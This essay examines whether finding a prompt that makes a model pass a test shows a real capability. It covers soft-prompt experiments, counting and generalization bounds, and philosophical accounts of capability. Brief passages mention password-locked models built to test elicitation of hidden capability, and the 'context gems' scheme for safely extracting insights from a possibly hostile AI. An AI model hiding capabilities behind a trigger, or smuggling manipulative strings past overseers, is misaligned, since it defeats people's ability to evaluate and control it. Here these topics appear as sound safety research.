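Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given one-layer transformer, there are simple data sets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce exactly. Part of the reason lies in the attention formula. If the last word of a question gives two earlier words influence in the ratio 3 to 1, adding a prompt reduces both shares by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Hsu and Lai avoid this problem because their whole question fits in one position.

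In *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, Wang and Lin (2025) used an optimizer to find prompts that let transformers with random weights memorize finite data sets. But memorizing a set of input-output pairs is not evidence that a network would succeed on new ones.

### Predicting coin flips

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that a search can find a prompt that works on new data. They had a network predict each coin flip in a sequence from the flips before it. The task is convenient because the best possible prediction is known exactly.

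In the Random Coins version, every sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. The best forecast of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so after three heads in four flips it is 4/6, or 67%. In the Two-Coin Mixture, the coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, with equal probability. After a single head, the 80% coin is four times as likely as the 20% coin, and the best forecast of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

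Genewein and colleagues used a small transformer with one attention layer, a width of 128 and random weights. Their soft prompt had six vectors, or 768 adjustable numbers. An optimizer adjusted them over 1,000 steps, using 256 sequences of 50 flips at each step. The researchers then tested the prompt on 2,048 other sequences of 200 flips each.

On both tasks the untrained transformer came close to the best possible predictions. This supports all three claims, since the optimizer found a prompt and the prompt worked on new random sequences, whose answers it could not have stored. However, the predictions got worse quickly after the 50th flip, where the sequences used in the search ended. This suggests that the prompt had set up a method that depended on sequence length rather than a general way of counting heads and tails. Increasing the prompt to 25 vectors hardly helped.

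Hard prompts did not work on the untrained transformer. The only tokens were heads and tails, so there were 64 possible six-token prompts, and Genewein and colleagues tried them all.

Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The prompts had very little effect. The search on the LSTM was slow and may not have finished, but they think more time was unlikely to change the result. After training on coin flips, transformers and LSTMs responded to prompts in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from what each design can do before training. A likely explanation is that attention takes averages, and the average of the past flips is the share of heads, which is most of what a network needs to predict the next flip. An LSTM with random weights has no built-in averaging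 step.

Training can also limit what a prompt can achieve. Genewein and colleagues trained both networks on Random Coins and then looked for prompts for other tasks. A soft prompt made the networks predict a single 20% coin as well as possible, but no prompt they found did the same for the Two-Coin Mixture, even with 25 vectors. A network that has learned Random Coins predicts as if the coin's bias followed a distribution with a single peak. More flips narrow that distribution but can't split it into two peaks at 20% and 80%. Changing the weights solved the problem. Englert and Lazić's theorem about image networks also suggests that training on one task can prevent a fixed input from making a network perform another.

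### Training only the embedding layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tried more demanding tasks but also trained more than a prompt. They froze the middle layers of a transformer, about 25 million weights, at random values and trained only the input layer, which holds the embeddings, including one for each position, and the output layer, which turns the final vector back into a token. These two layers had between 90,000 and 630,000 trainable weights, depending on the task.

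There were four tasks:

- Modular addition means adding two numbers and starting again from 0 at 199, so that 150 + 60 gives 11.
- In the retrieval task, the network gets up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers, and must give its value. For "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" the answer is 2.
- Decimal addition uses two ten-digit numbers, written with their digits in reverse order.
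- In the parenthesis task, the network decides whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median percent accuracy on held-out items over ten runs. "Ends only" means that the middle layers kept their random weights.

| Task | Ends only, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Ends only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
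| Retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Parentheses | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

With enough width, random middle layers did as well as trained ones. (Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% to poorly chosen training settings.) Transformers with random middle layers also beat a fully trained LSTM of the same width on decimal addition, where the LSTM reached 53%. At a width of 16, though, fully trained transformers did better on every task. A random network apparently needs a lot of spare capacity before some part of it happens to do the right calculation.

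The variant closest to prompting trains only the input layer. It reached 100% on three of the tasks, but on modular addition the input code it learned got 68.3% of the training sums right and only 1.2% of the held-out ones. Training the output layer as well brought the held-out score to 100%. Training the output layer alone did not give near-perfect accuracy on any task.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in a transformer before training and only need the right encoding. The retrieval task supports this conclusion, because the random attention layers link each value to its marker and then the final marker to the matching value, much as they do in trained models. The evidence from modular addition is less clear. After training, the embeddings for the numbers form a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so adding with wraparound becomes adding angles.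 The random layers still have to combine the two angles, but the trained embeddings already supply a good part of the arithmetic.

Zhong and Andreas trace the method's limits to the number of dimensions a task needs. A wide random network can do a calculation that fits into a few directions of its internal space, because the trained input and output layers can steer the signals into those directions. Zhong and Andreas tested this by having random networks of width 512 imitate small networks. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

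Transformers with random middle layers were also bad at memorizing arbitrary facts. A fully trained transformer of width 128 learned 262,144 random pairs with 80.5% accuracy, while one with random middle layers reached 4.5%. The second network had fewer trainable parameters and also stored less in each, about 0.4 bits compared with 2.9.

Language requires both memorized facts and rules, and the results were in between. Zhong and Andreas trained networks on simple children's stories. A network with random middle layers and a width of 512 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 7%, compared with 26% for a fully trained one. A fully trained transformer only 32 wide did about as well as the partly random network, with less than a tenth as many trainable parameters. Given the start of a story about a boy named Max and his tower of toy blocks, the partly random network wrote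 mostly grammatical sentences that stayed with Max and the tower, but the story made little sense.

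## How much a prompt can supply: length, search and chance

The length of a hard prompt limits how much information it can hold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token is a choice among 50,000 possibilities. Since 2^15.6 is about 50,000, a token carries at most 15.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An answer key also has a size in bits. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the key to 1,000 four-option questions takes 2,000 bits, and a prompt of 129 tokens has room for all of it. (Researchers can also count in bits what a model absorbs during fine-tuning, which changes its weights.)

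Prompts of 128 tokens or fewer cannot produce every possible answer key for a test of 1,000 four-option questions. A frozen model that always gives its most likely answer produces one fixed set of answers for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000^128 such prompts, which is about a quarter of the 4^1,000 possible keys.

Real models may not be able to decode a key this dense. A readable key such as "Question 1: C" takes several tokens per question. The limit of 15.6 bits per token holds for any model, however well it decodes.

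### The best of all ten-token prompts

A prompt too short to hold the whole answer key can still raise the score. Ten tokens hold 156 bits, enough to spell out 78 answers. If the model guesses the rest, it gets about 83% of 100 questions right, or 31% of 1,000. A search can do better because the prompt doesn't have to spell out answers one at a time. There are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, each leading the model to its own set of answers, and the search only has to find the prompt whose answers best match the key.

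To see how well the best sheet can do, assume that the key is independent of the model, as if someone had drawn the correct letters at random after training. For any one prompt, the model's answers are then n guesses, each with a 25% chance of being right. The probability that a fraction a or more of them are right is at most

exp(−n · D(a)), with D(a) = a · ln(a / 0.25) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / 0.75)

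D(a) is zero at a = 25% and grows as a rises above it. The probability that at least one of many prompts reaches a is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), which for all ten-token prompts gives

50,000^10 · exp(−n · D(a)) = exp(108.2 − n · D(a))

With 1,000 questions and a = 47%, n · D(a) is 112.7, so there is at most about a 1% chance that any ten-token prompt gets a model with no relevant knowledge to 47%. With 100 questions, D(a) has to be ten times as large to give the same 1% limit, so the bound rules out only scores of 95% or more. The plant-disease model scored 91 out of 100, so ten well-chosen tokens could in principle have produced that score without any botanical knowledge in the weights.

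These limits hold for any search method, because they cover every prompt the search could return. A model's score comes close to them only if its answers vary widely from prompt to prompt. If the prompt hardly affects the answers, the score stays near 25%.

The independence assumption fails if the model knows the subject, if it has seen the test, or if the answer key has a pattern. For example, if C is correct 40% of the time, a prompt that makes the model always choose C scores 40% with very little information. Shuffling the options prevents this. Other choices also count if someone makes them while looking at the scores. Picking the best of 1,000 scoring rules adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the 108.2 in the formula, about as much as two-thirds of a token.

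### Selection by luck

No real search tries 10^47 prompts, but even a small one benefits from luck. Suppose 1,000 people who know nothing about plants each guess the answers to 100 four-option botany questions. They average 25 right, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and the best typically scores about 39. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best would get only about 29%, because luck averages out more over a longer test.

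A search that learns from its scores can do much better than independent guessing. Suppose a model answers 100 four-choice questions by copying from a list in the prompt. The search can start with a list of 100 A's, try B, C and D in the first position, keep whichever letter scores highest, and move on to the second. After at most 300 tries, the list is the complete answer key. An evaluator therefore can't judge from the number of tries alone how much information a search put into a prompt.

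The remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out items. The guesser who got 39 would then drop back to about 25. If there are no held-out items, a generalization bound limits how much the search score can overstate the prompt's accuracy on new questions:

√((L · ln V + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here L is the prompt's length in tokens, V the size of the vocabulary and n the number of search questions. The bound holds for all prompts of that length at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single prompt, the probability that the score on n questions exceeds the true accuracy by more than g is at most exp(−2ng²). The same union bound multiplies this by the number of prompts, V^L. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for g gives the formula.

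For a ten-token prompt at 95% confidence, the possible overstatement is about 0.24 with 1,000 search questions and 0.075 with 10,000. With 100 questions it is 0.75, which is of almost no use to an evaluator.

About 270 held-out questions give the same guarantee of 0.075 as 10,000 search questions. The search settles on one prompt before anyone uses the held-out questions, so the term L · ln V disappears. Both guarantees require the questions to be a random sample from the population the evaluator cares about, so neither applies to a different kind of question.

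### How the bound compares with measured errors

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this bound to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. They built a short prompt for each category of picture one token at a time, searching the vocabulary at each step for the token that gave the fewest errors. Here L is the total length of all the category prompts. The table shows error rates in percent for the larger of two CLIP models. OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

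| Test | Error on search images | Error on new images | Limit from prompt length | Limit from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |

The last column uses a tighter bound. The simple formula treats all prompts of the same length as equally likely, so a natural phrase adds as much to the bound as a random string. Akinwande and colleagues instead used a language model to calculate the prompt's probability P and replaced L · ln V with −ln P, plus some small corrections. A likely phrase has a smaller −ln P, which makes the bound tighter.

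They also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the share of random labels grew, accuracy fell on both the images used in the search and new ones, so the prompts could not memorize the random labels. The counting argument predicts this, because ten prompts of five tokens each hold about 780 bits, while random labels for 50,000 training images in ten categories take about 166,000.

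The guarantee depends on CLIP not having trained on the search images, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check because CLIP's training data are not public. The guarantee is also loose for small data sets. With 20 images per category of CIFAR-10, the measured error was 14%, but the sharper limit on the error was 63% and the length-based limit was 168%, which is meaningless because error cannot exceed 100%.

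Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful guarantees from small samples. They searched for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech, using at most 160 comments to score each prompt. Before calculating a prompt's probability, they gave the language model a sentence describing the task, which made relevant prompts more probable, so they took fewer bits to encode. The search produced "Is this hate speech?", which took only 25 bits. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 46.8%, which is still weak for a yes-or-no task. The measured error was 11.2%.

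When Madras and colleagues searched for accuracy alone, they got a much longer question, 120 bits long. Its error was 8.7% on the search comments, compared with 13.1% for the short question, but 14.1% on new comments, compared with 11.2%. The theory would predict this reversal, although with so few comments some of the difference may be chance.

### Prompts chosen with examples that nobody counted

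Data used to search for a prompt can also affect a result without being reported. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined the claim that language models learn new tasks from a handful of examples, and pointed out that researchers had often used many more labeled examples to choose the wording of the prompt without counting them.

One study tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate wordings, and the study chose among them using only the five examples that also went into the prompt. One method left out each example in turn and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four. Prompts chosen this way scored 5–7 percentage points lower than the prompts with the best held-out accuracy, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With GPT-3,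 the largest model, this method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

Choosing one of 12 wordings supplies less than 4 bits of information, far too little to serve as a hidden answer key. The facts must have been in the weights, and a good wording helped the models retrieve them. Some of the 5–7 points are probably luck, since Perez and colleagues estimated accuracy on only 120 questions for each kind of fact. The models did have the knowledge, but the earlier reports were wrong about how many examples it takes to get such a score.

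### What hard prompts cannot do

An evaluator may also want to know whether a suitable prompt exists at all. Yu and colleagues proved that, in general, it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a given length limit brings a given transformer to a target loss on a set of questions with answers. A given prompt is easy to check, but finding one that reaches the target is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

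The proof translates 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into this form. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. For each puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a task with a single question.

No fast method can find a suitable prompt in all cases, unless every problem of this kind turns out to be easy. This is a worst-case result, and the proof uses specially built hard cases, so a search on an ordinary model may succeed quickly.

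Some tasks have no suitable hard prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers within a given loss, even if the prompt's length can grow as a fixed power of the answers' length (its square or cube, for example). The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't answer both correctly when the right answers differ.

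Prompts much shorter than the answer can't produce every possible answer, because there are more possible long answers than short prompts. A short prompt's influence also fades as the model writes, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the text.

A very long prompt can leave the question with little influence on the answer. If 10,000 prompt tokens and 20 question tokens all counted equally in attention, the question would make up only 0.2% of the average. A trained model can give the question much more weight than that, but a given model's weights limit how much, so a long enough prompt still outweighs the question. Yu and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, a prompt that makes the model give a certain answer to one question makes it give the same answer, with almost the same loss, to any other question with the same length and last token. The theorem doesn't give that length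 for any particular commercial model.

They illustrated these results with 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. They tried a short instruction to write a strict proof step by step, a hint for each problem condensed from its own answer, and a long prompt with all 90 hints. These are the numbers of problems each model solved in one attempt:

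| Model | No prompt | Short instruction | Hint for that problem | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

Giving the models all 90 hints worked less well than giving them only the right one, partly because they sometimes followed a hint meant for another problem. But the long prompt still worked much better than no prompt, so the models were clearly still using the questions.

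For an evaluator, the origin of the hints matters more than their length. Yu and colleagues wrote the hints from the answers, and with all 90 hints in a single fixed prompt, Qwen-14B solved more than three times as many problems as before. The final answers alone would take much less space than the hints. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, or about 10 bits each, so a perfectly efficient encoding of all 90 answers would fit into 58 tokens.

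Yu and colleagues also proved a generalization bound that, like the simpler one, shrinks as the number of search questions grows relative to the prompt's length. For ten tokens and 1,000 questions, it is about four times as loose. More importantly, they constructed a transformer and a set of questions for which a long enough prompt makes the transformer answer the search questions correctly and nearly all others incorrectly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 search questions, about 460 tokens is long enough at 95% confidence. So a guarantee that covers every transformer requires more search questions than the prompt has tokens, up to constant factors.

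### Why soft prompts hold more

Counting tokens doesn't limit what a soft prompt can supply, because its numbers don't come from a fixed list. With unlimited decimals, even one number could encode the answer key to any test. If 1 to 4 stand for A to D, the key C, A, D, A, B becomes 0.31412, and a longer key just takes more digits. The kernel-regression prompt for random transformers likewise stored its answers as numbers. With infinitely many possible prompts, the union bound gives no limit.

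Computers round numbers, however, so the count is finite again. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculated that a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. That is enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, or for the answer key to 16,384 four-option questions.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turned this into a general limit. If a prompt has m vectors of d numbers each, the numbers lie between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer than ε, then the prompt can produce at most

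(1 + 2r/ε)^(d · m)

different outputs. Finer rounding makes ε smaller and the limit higher. The longest text that a prompt can reliably make a model produce therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of vectors. Measured limits were within a factor of ten of the predicted ones.

Even with perfect precision, a soft prompt's memory has limits. Nearby prompts produce nearly the same output, so an evaluator who accepts small errors in the output can treat them as one prompt. How near they must be depends on the model's sensitivity, the most its output can change for a given change in its input. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) compared the number of prompts that remain distinct with the number of possible answer sets. They proved that the number of question–answer pairs a model can reliably memorize from a prompt grows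 at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of an answer. Beyond that limit, the share of possible answer sets that prompts can produce shrinks exponentially.

They also proved a cap that holds however long the prompt is. In a very long prompt, attention depends mainly on the proportions in which different vectors occur, and the model can distinguish only finitely many mixtures. But the formula for the cap raises the model's sensitivity to the power d, which is in the hundreds or thousands. The cap can therefore be extremely high, so the limit that grows with length is more useful in practice.

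A proof that a soft prompt can memorize something may also require an impossibly long prompt. Meyer and colleagues calculated that Hu and colleagues' construction would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorize two short question–answer pairs in a model as wide as BERT, an early language model.

### How much of the room models can use

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much text real models can reproduce from one vector. They froze the model, placed an adjustable vector before a text and searched for vector values that made the model predict the text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model can't predict from its knowledge of language, the limit was 792 tokens.

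Counting the bits of uncertainty about the text that the vector removed separates its contribution from the model's own knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for both kinds of text. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, it removed about 2,100 to 2,300 bits. That is only about 7% of the theoretical maximum of 32,768 bits, but it is as much information as the answer key to 1,000 four-option questions.

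The 99% accuracy figure overstates how well the models can reproduce the text, because the test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that models with 99% accuracy on this test often produced almost none of the text when generating it on their own. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and everything after them went wrong. The researchers therefore built up the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step. Llama-3.1-8B still recovered an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector, so a single vector does have a large capacity.

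But a model can't necessarily use a text stored this way. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped, even with the original text also present. When the models had to write out their answers, they failed almost completely. A soft prompt might still hold a usable answer key, because these vectors were optimized only for recitation. Optimizing for test scores would instead select vectors that help with the test.

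Plenty of room doesn't guarantee that a prompt can produce a given behavior, either, as Genewein and colleagues found with the Two-Coin Mixture.

A soft prompt can hold so much information that a good score on the search questions is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. For a single vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, the generalization bound requires about two million search questions to guarantee that the score is overstated by no more than 0.075, compared with 10,000 for ten ordinary tokens. About 270 held-out questions are enough in both cases.

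## Does passing with some input show a capability?

A held-out score tells an evaluator whether a prompt works on new questions, but not whether the model could do the task before someone supplied the prompt. It is natural to assume that a model can do whatever someone has managed to get it to do. Taken literally, that assumption leads to an absurd conclusion:

1. For almost any model and any test, some input makes the model pass.
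2. A model that passes a test with some input has the capability that the test measures.
3. Therefore, almost every model has almost every capability.

If the conclusion were true, an untrained network would be capable in botany, and evaluators could report the same capabilities for every model. So at least one premise is false as stated.

### Does a passing input always exist?

Premise 1 is trivially true of any model that follows instructions if the input can differ for each question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a prompting strategy as any function that turns a test question into an input. In a test of addition, one strategy turns the numbers 23 and 34 into "What is 23 + 34?" Another computes the sum first and produces "Output 57". With the second strategy, any model that can copy a number gets a perfect score.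 The usual rule that every question gets the same prompt excludes this strategy.

Under that rule, premise 1 has many exceptions. A frame can't reprogram a linear model. In the coin-flip experiments, soft prompts hardly affected the untrained LSTM, and no hard prompt worked on the untrained transformer. A short hard prompt can't hold the answers to a long test. An answer key is useless if the evaluator writes the questions after the input is fixed.

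So premise 1 is false in general, but it holds often enough to be a problem for evaluators. A model that follows instructions can pass a public benchmark of a few hundred multiple-choice questions if a prompt of a few thousand tokens lists the answers. Keeping the questions private doesn't always rule out a passing input. Hsu and Lai's prompts exist for almost every random transformer of the kind they studied, and the prompts work on new questions if the function is smooth and has few dimensions. Unless premise 2 is flawed, we would still have to credit far too many models with far too many capabilities.

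### What it means to have a capability

Premise 2 is close to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which says that a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and how text is split into tokens. Harding and Sharadin think this definition is wrong, though they suggest that machine-learning practitioners generally work with it.

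The word "reliably" rules out success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of answering any exam correctly, yet it has almost no abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) quantifies the reliability requirement, counting a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a set threshold.

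A good reason to allow any background conditions is the distinction cognitive scientists draw between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it successfully on some occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the distinction to AI systems. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a dark room, but he still has the ability. On this view, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with "Reply with one letter and nothing else" had the ability both times.

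But Kevin could get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. He may have already seen these vases with their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin describe similar cases in language models. GPT-4 had largely memorized a well-known data set of causes and effects. BERT scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, mostly by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

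Some definitions avoid the absurd conclusion by making capability relative to the evaluation. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. If the protocol includes the winning prompt, then the plant-disease model is capable of scoring 91 out of 100 under that protocol. But we can't infer from that score how the model will do on other questions or with another prompt.

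*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a stricter definition from psychological testing, in which a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Evaluators rate how demanding each item is and estimate the capability from how success falls as the demands rise. If a score drops from 91 to 25 on new questions of the same difficulty, the 91 was not a sign of such a property.

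The choice between these definitions affects what a score means, even for evaluators who never make it explicitly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. An evaluator who reports the best score from a long prompt search without further comment has in effect accepted premise 2.

### Five restrictions on the input

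One could keep premise 2 and restrict which inputs count. Five cases show what each restriction would do:

- **Answer key:** the prompt lists the correct letters for the plant-disease test.
- **Textbook:** the prompt is a one-page guide to plant diseases.
- **Random transformer:** a soft prompt stores samples of a function, and attention interpolates between them.
- **Square counter:** a learned frame makes an ImageNet classifier count white squares.
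- **Password:** the model answers botany questions correctly only if the prompt contains a secret string. (Researchers train such models on purpose, to test methods of elicitation.)

Most people would say the password model knows botany, but the answer-key model and the random transformer lack the tested ability. The textbook and the square counter are harder to judge.

Suppose an input counts only if a person or search program fixed it before seeing the test items. This rule excludes only the answer key. The botany guide still counts because its author never saw the questions, and the random transformer's prompt and the square counter's frame still count because neither depended on the test items.

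Requiring instead that the input be shorter than the answers would make the result depend on the number of questions, which doesn't affect what a model is able to do. A page of 800 tokens can hold up to about 12,500 bits, so it would be too long for a test of 100 four-option questions, whose answers take 200 bits, but short enough for a test of 10,000, whose answers take 20,000. The square counter's frame has about 264,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, it is longer than the correct counts for 100,000 images but shorter than those for two million. The requirement can also exclude a real ability, because a password of 20 random tokens takes 312 bits, more than the answers to the 100 questions. Length is still useful to know because it limits how much of a score the input could account for, but it doesn't show how much the input did account for.

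The effort needed to find the input matters a great deal, but setting a limit on it has a different problem, because it depends on people and their resources as well as on the model. Someone who has the answers can type an answer key in a minute, while someone who doesn't must first answer the questions. A password of ten random tokens takes no effort for the person who chose it to find, but nobody else will guess it. Under such a limit, the same model would have the ability relative to one person and lack it relative to another.

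Requiring success on new items rules out the answer key but not the textbook or the password. For the other examples, the result depends on which items count as new. The stored samples of y = x² work for x between 0 and 2, but at x = 5 they give 4 instead of 25. The square counter fails on eleven squares because it has no label for that number.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates the general difficulty by asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning divisible by a smaller number other than 1. This question belongs both to a problem people find very hard, telling whether any given large number is composite, and to a very easy one, doing so for large numbers that end in 0. Someone who knows only that large numbers ending in 0 are composite would get every new item right if all the new items ended in 0. An evaluator therefore has to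 specify the range of questions the capability covers before drawing new ones.

Finally, an input might count only if success depends on the trained weights. This criterion excludes the random transformer but not the answer key. An untrained model can't read "Question 1: C", so passing with the answer key depends on training, though not on training in botany. There is no direct evidence on whether the criterion excludes the square counter, because Elsayed and colleagues tried random weights on digits but not on squares.

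The table shows whether a pass would still count under each restriction.

| Case | Fixed before the items | Shorter than the answers | Cheap to find | Works on new items | Needs trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | No | No | Yes, with the answers | No | Yes |
| Textbook | Yes | On a long test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random transformer | Yes | On a long test | Yes, with samples | Near the samples | No |
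| Square counter | Yes | On a very long test | With labeled images and the weights | Within ten counts | Unknown |
| Password | Yes | Usually | Only for those who know it | Yes | Yes |

No single column matches the ordinary verdicts. Requiring both success on new items and dependence on trained weights comes closest, since it excludes the answer key and the random transformer but keeps the password. It also keeps the textbook, which may be correct if the claim is worded carefully. If a model passes only with the guide, we can say that it can identify plant diseases when it has a guide.

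Researchers can measure the two parts of such a claim separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes three scores on a task that depends on earlier steps. "Natural" capability is the score when nobody supplies the results of those steps, "intrinsic" capability is the score with correct results supplied, and "resilience" is the score with false ones. In the botany example, an evaluator would run the test with no guide, with the correct guide, and with a guide whose disease names have been swapped. A model that relies entirely on the guide will get almost everything wrong with the swapped version, while one that already knew the diseases may ignore the errors.

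### The "context gems" exchange

An online discussion of an idea called "context gems" centered on the same problem. The proposer wanted to get useful insights from a very capable AI model that might be hostile, while reading as little of its output as possible. The strong model would write short strings about some subject, and researchers would put each string in a weaker model's context and see whether the weaker model's benchmark score improved. If the score rose a lot, the string might contain a real insight that people could perhaps benefit from reading too.

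A commenter objected that an attacker can make a language model output any text by choosing the right string. With enough attempts, the strong model could produce any benchmark score within its own ability, so a higher score for the weak model would not be evidence that the string was harmless or instructive. The commenter was using premise 1 to object to premise 2.

The proposer replied that the strong model need not see the benchmark questions, and that a short string may not have room for all the correct answers. Those are the first two restrictions in the table, and together they make a plain answer key very unlikely. The string can still teach the weak model something true about the subject, and the scheme is meant to find short texts that do this. But for someone evaluating the weak model, a good gem is like a small textbook, and the improved score is mostly evidence of what the strong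 model knows.

### Checking what the model is doing

Harding and Sharadin repair premise 2 by restricting the outputs instead of the inputs. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output directed at the task, and don't claim that models have intentions.

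They also propose a test for it. The output should change when someone changes the question in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when someone changes only the wording. This test can catch a model that answers 23 + 34 correctly without adding. If a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is correct, but it will still be 57 when the user changes 23 to 24. If the user instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57, the answer will probably change when the user writes "plus" instead of "+".

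An evaluator using this method runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

This account handles the answer key well. If the evaluator replaces the rose in question 1 with a wheat plant that has a different disease, the model still answers C, so its output was not directed at identifying diseases. The account also explains the password model, which doesn't try without the password and succeeds with it. Harding and Sharadin describe safety training in a similar way: it mostly makes a model try less often to produce harmful text, without changing how successful it is when it does try.

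They admit that if such training worked perfectly, a model might never try under any prompt and still satisfy the condition "if it tried, it would succeed", although most people would say that it had lost the ability. One possible amendment requires the action to be practically available, which for a language model means having some real probability of producing the relevant text.

The analysis is less helpful when the input teaches the model. With the textbook in the prompt, the model's answers change with the symptoms and not with the wording, so it passes the test. The square counter should also pass if its count goes up when someone adds a square and stays the same when someone moves one. For the random transformer, a different x gives a different answer, and the input is a single number, so it has no wording to change. Harding and Sharadin say their test doesn't suit every task and an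 evaluator may need to look inside the model. Better questions can also help. At x = 5, squaring and averaging stored samples give very different answers, so one question there shows which the network is doing.

The conditional analysis therefore excludes answers that are correct by coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge behind a correct answer came from the weights or the prompt.

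### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of premise 1, in which the "model" is a rock. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited set of states according to fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his construction. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so if we divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, the rock's states in each stage differ from those in every other. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. If we label the rock's states in stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and those in stages 2, 4 and 6 "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

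Searle (1990) similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation always depends on an observer's interpretation and never on physics alone.

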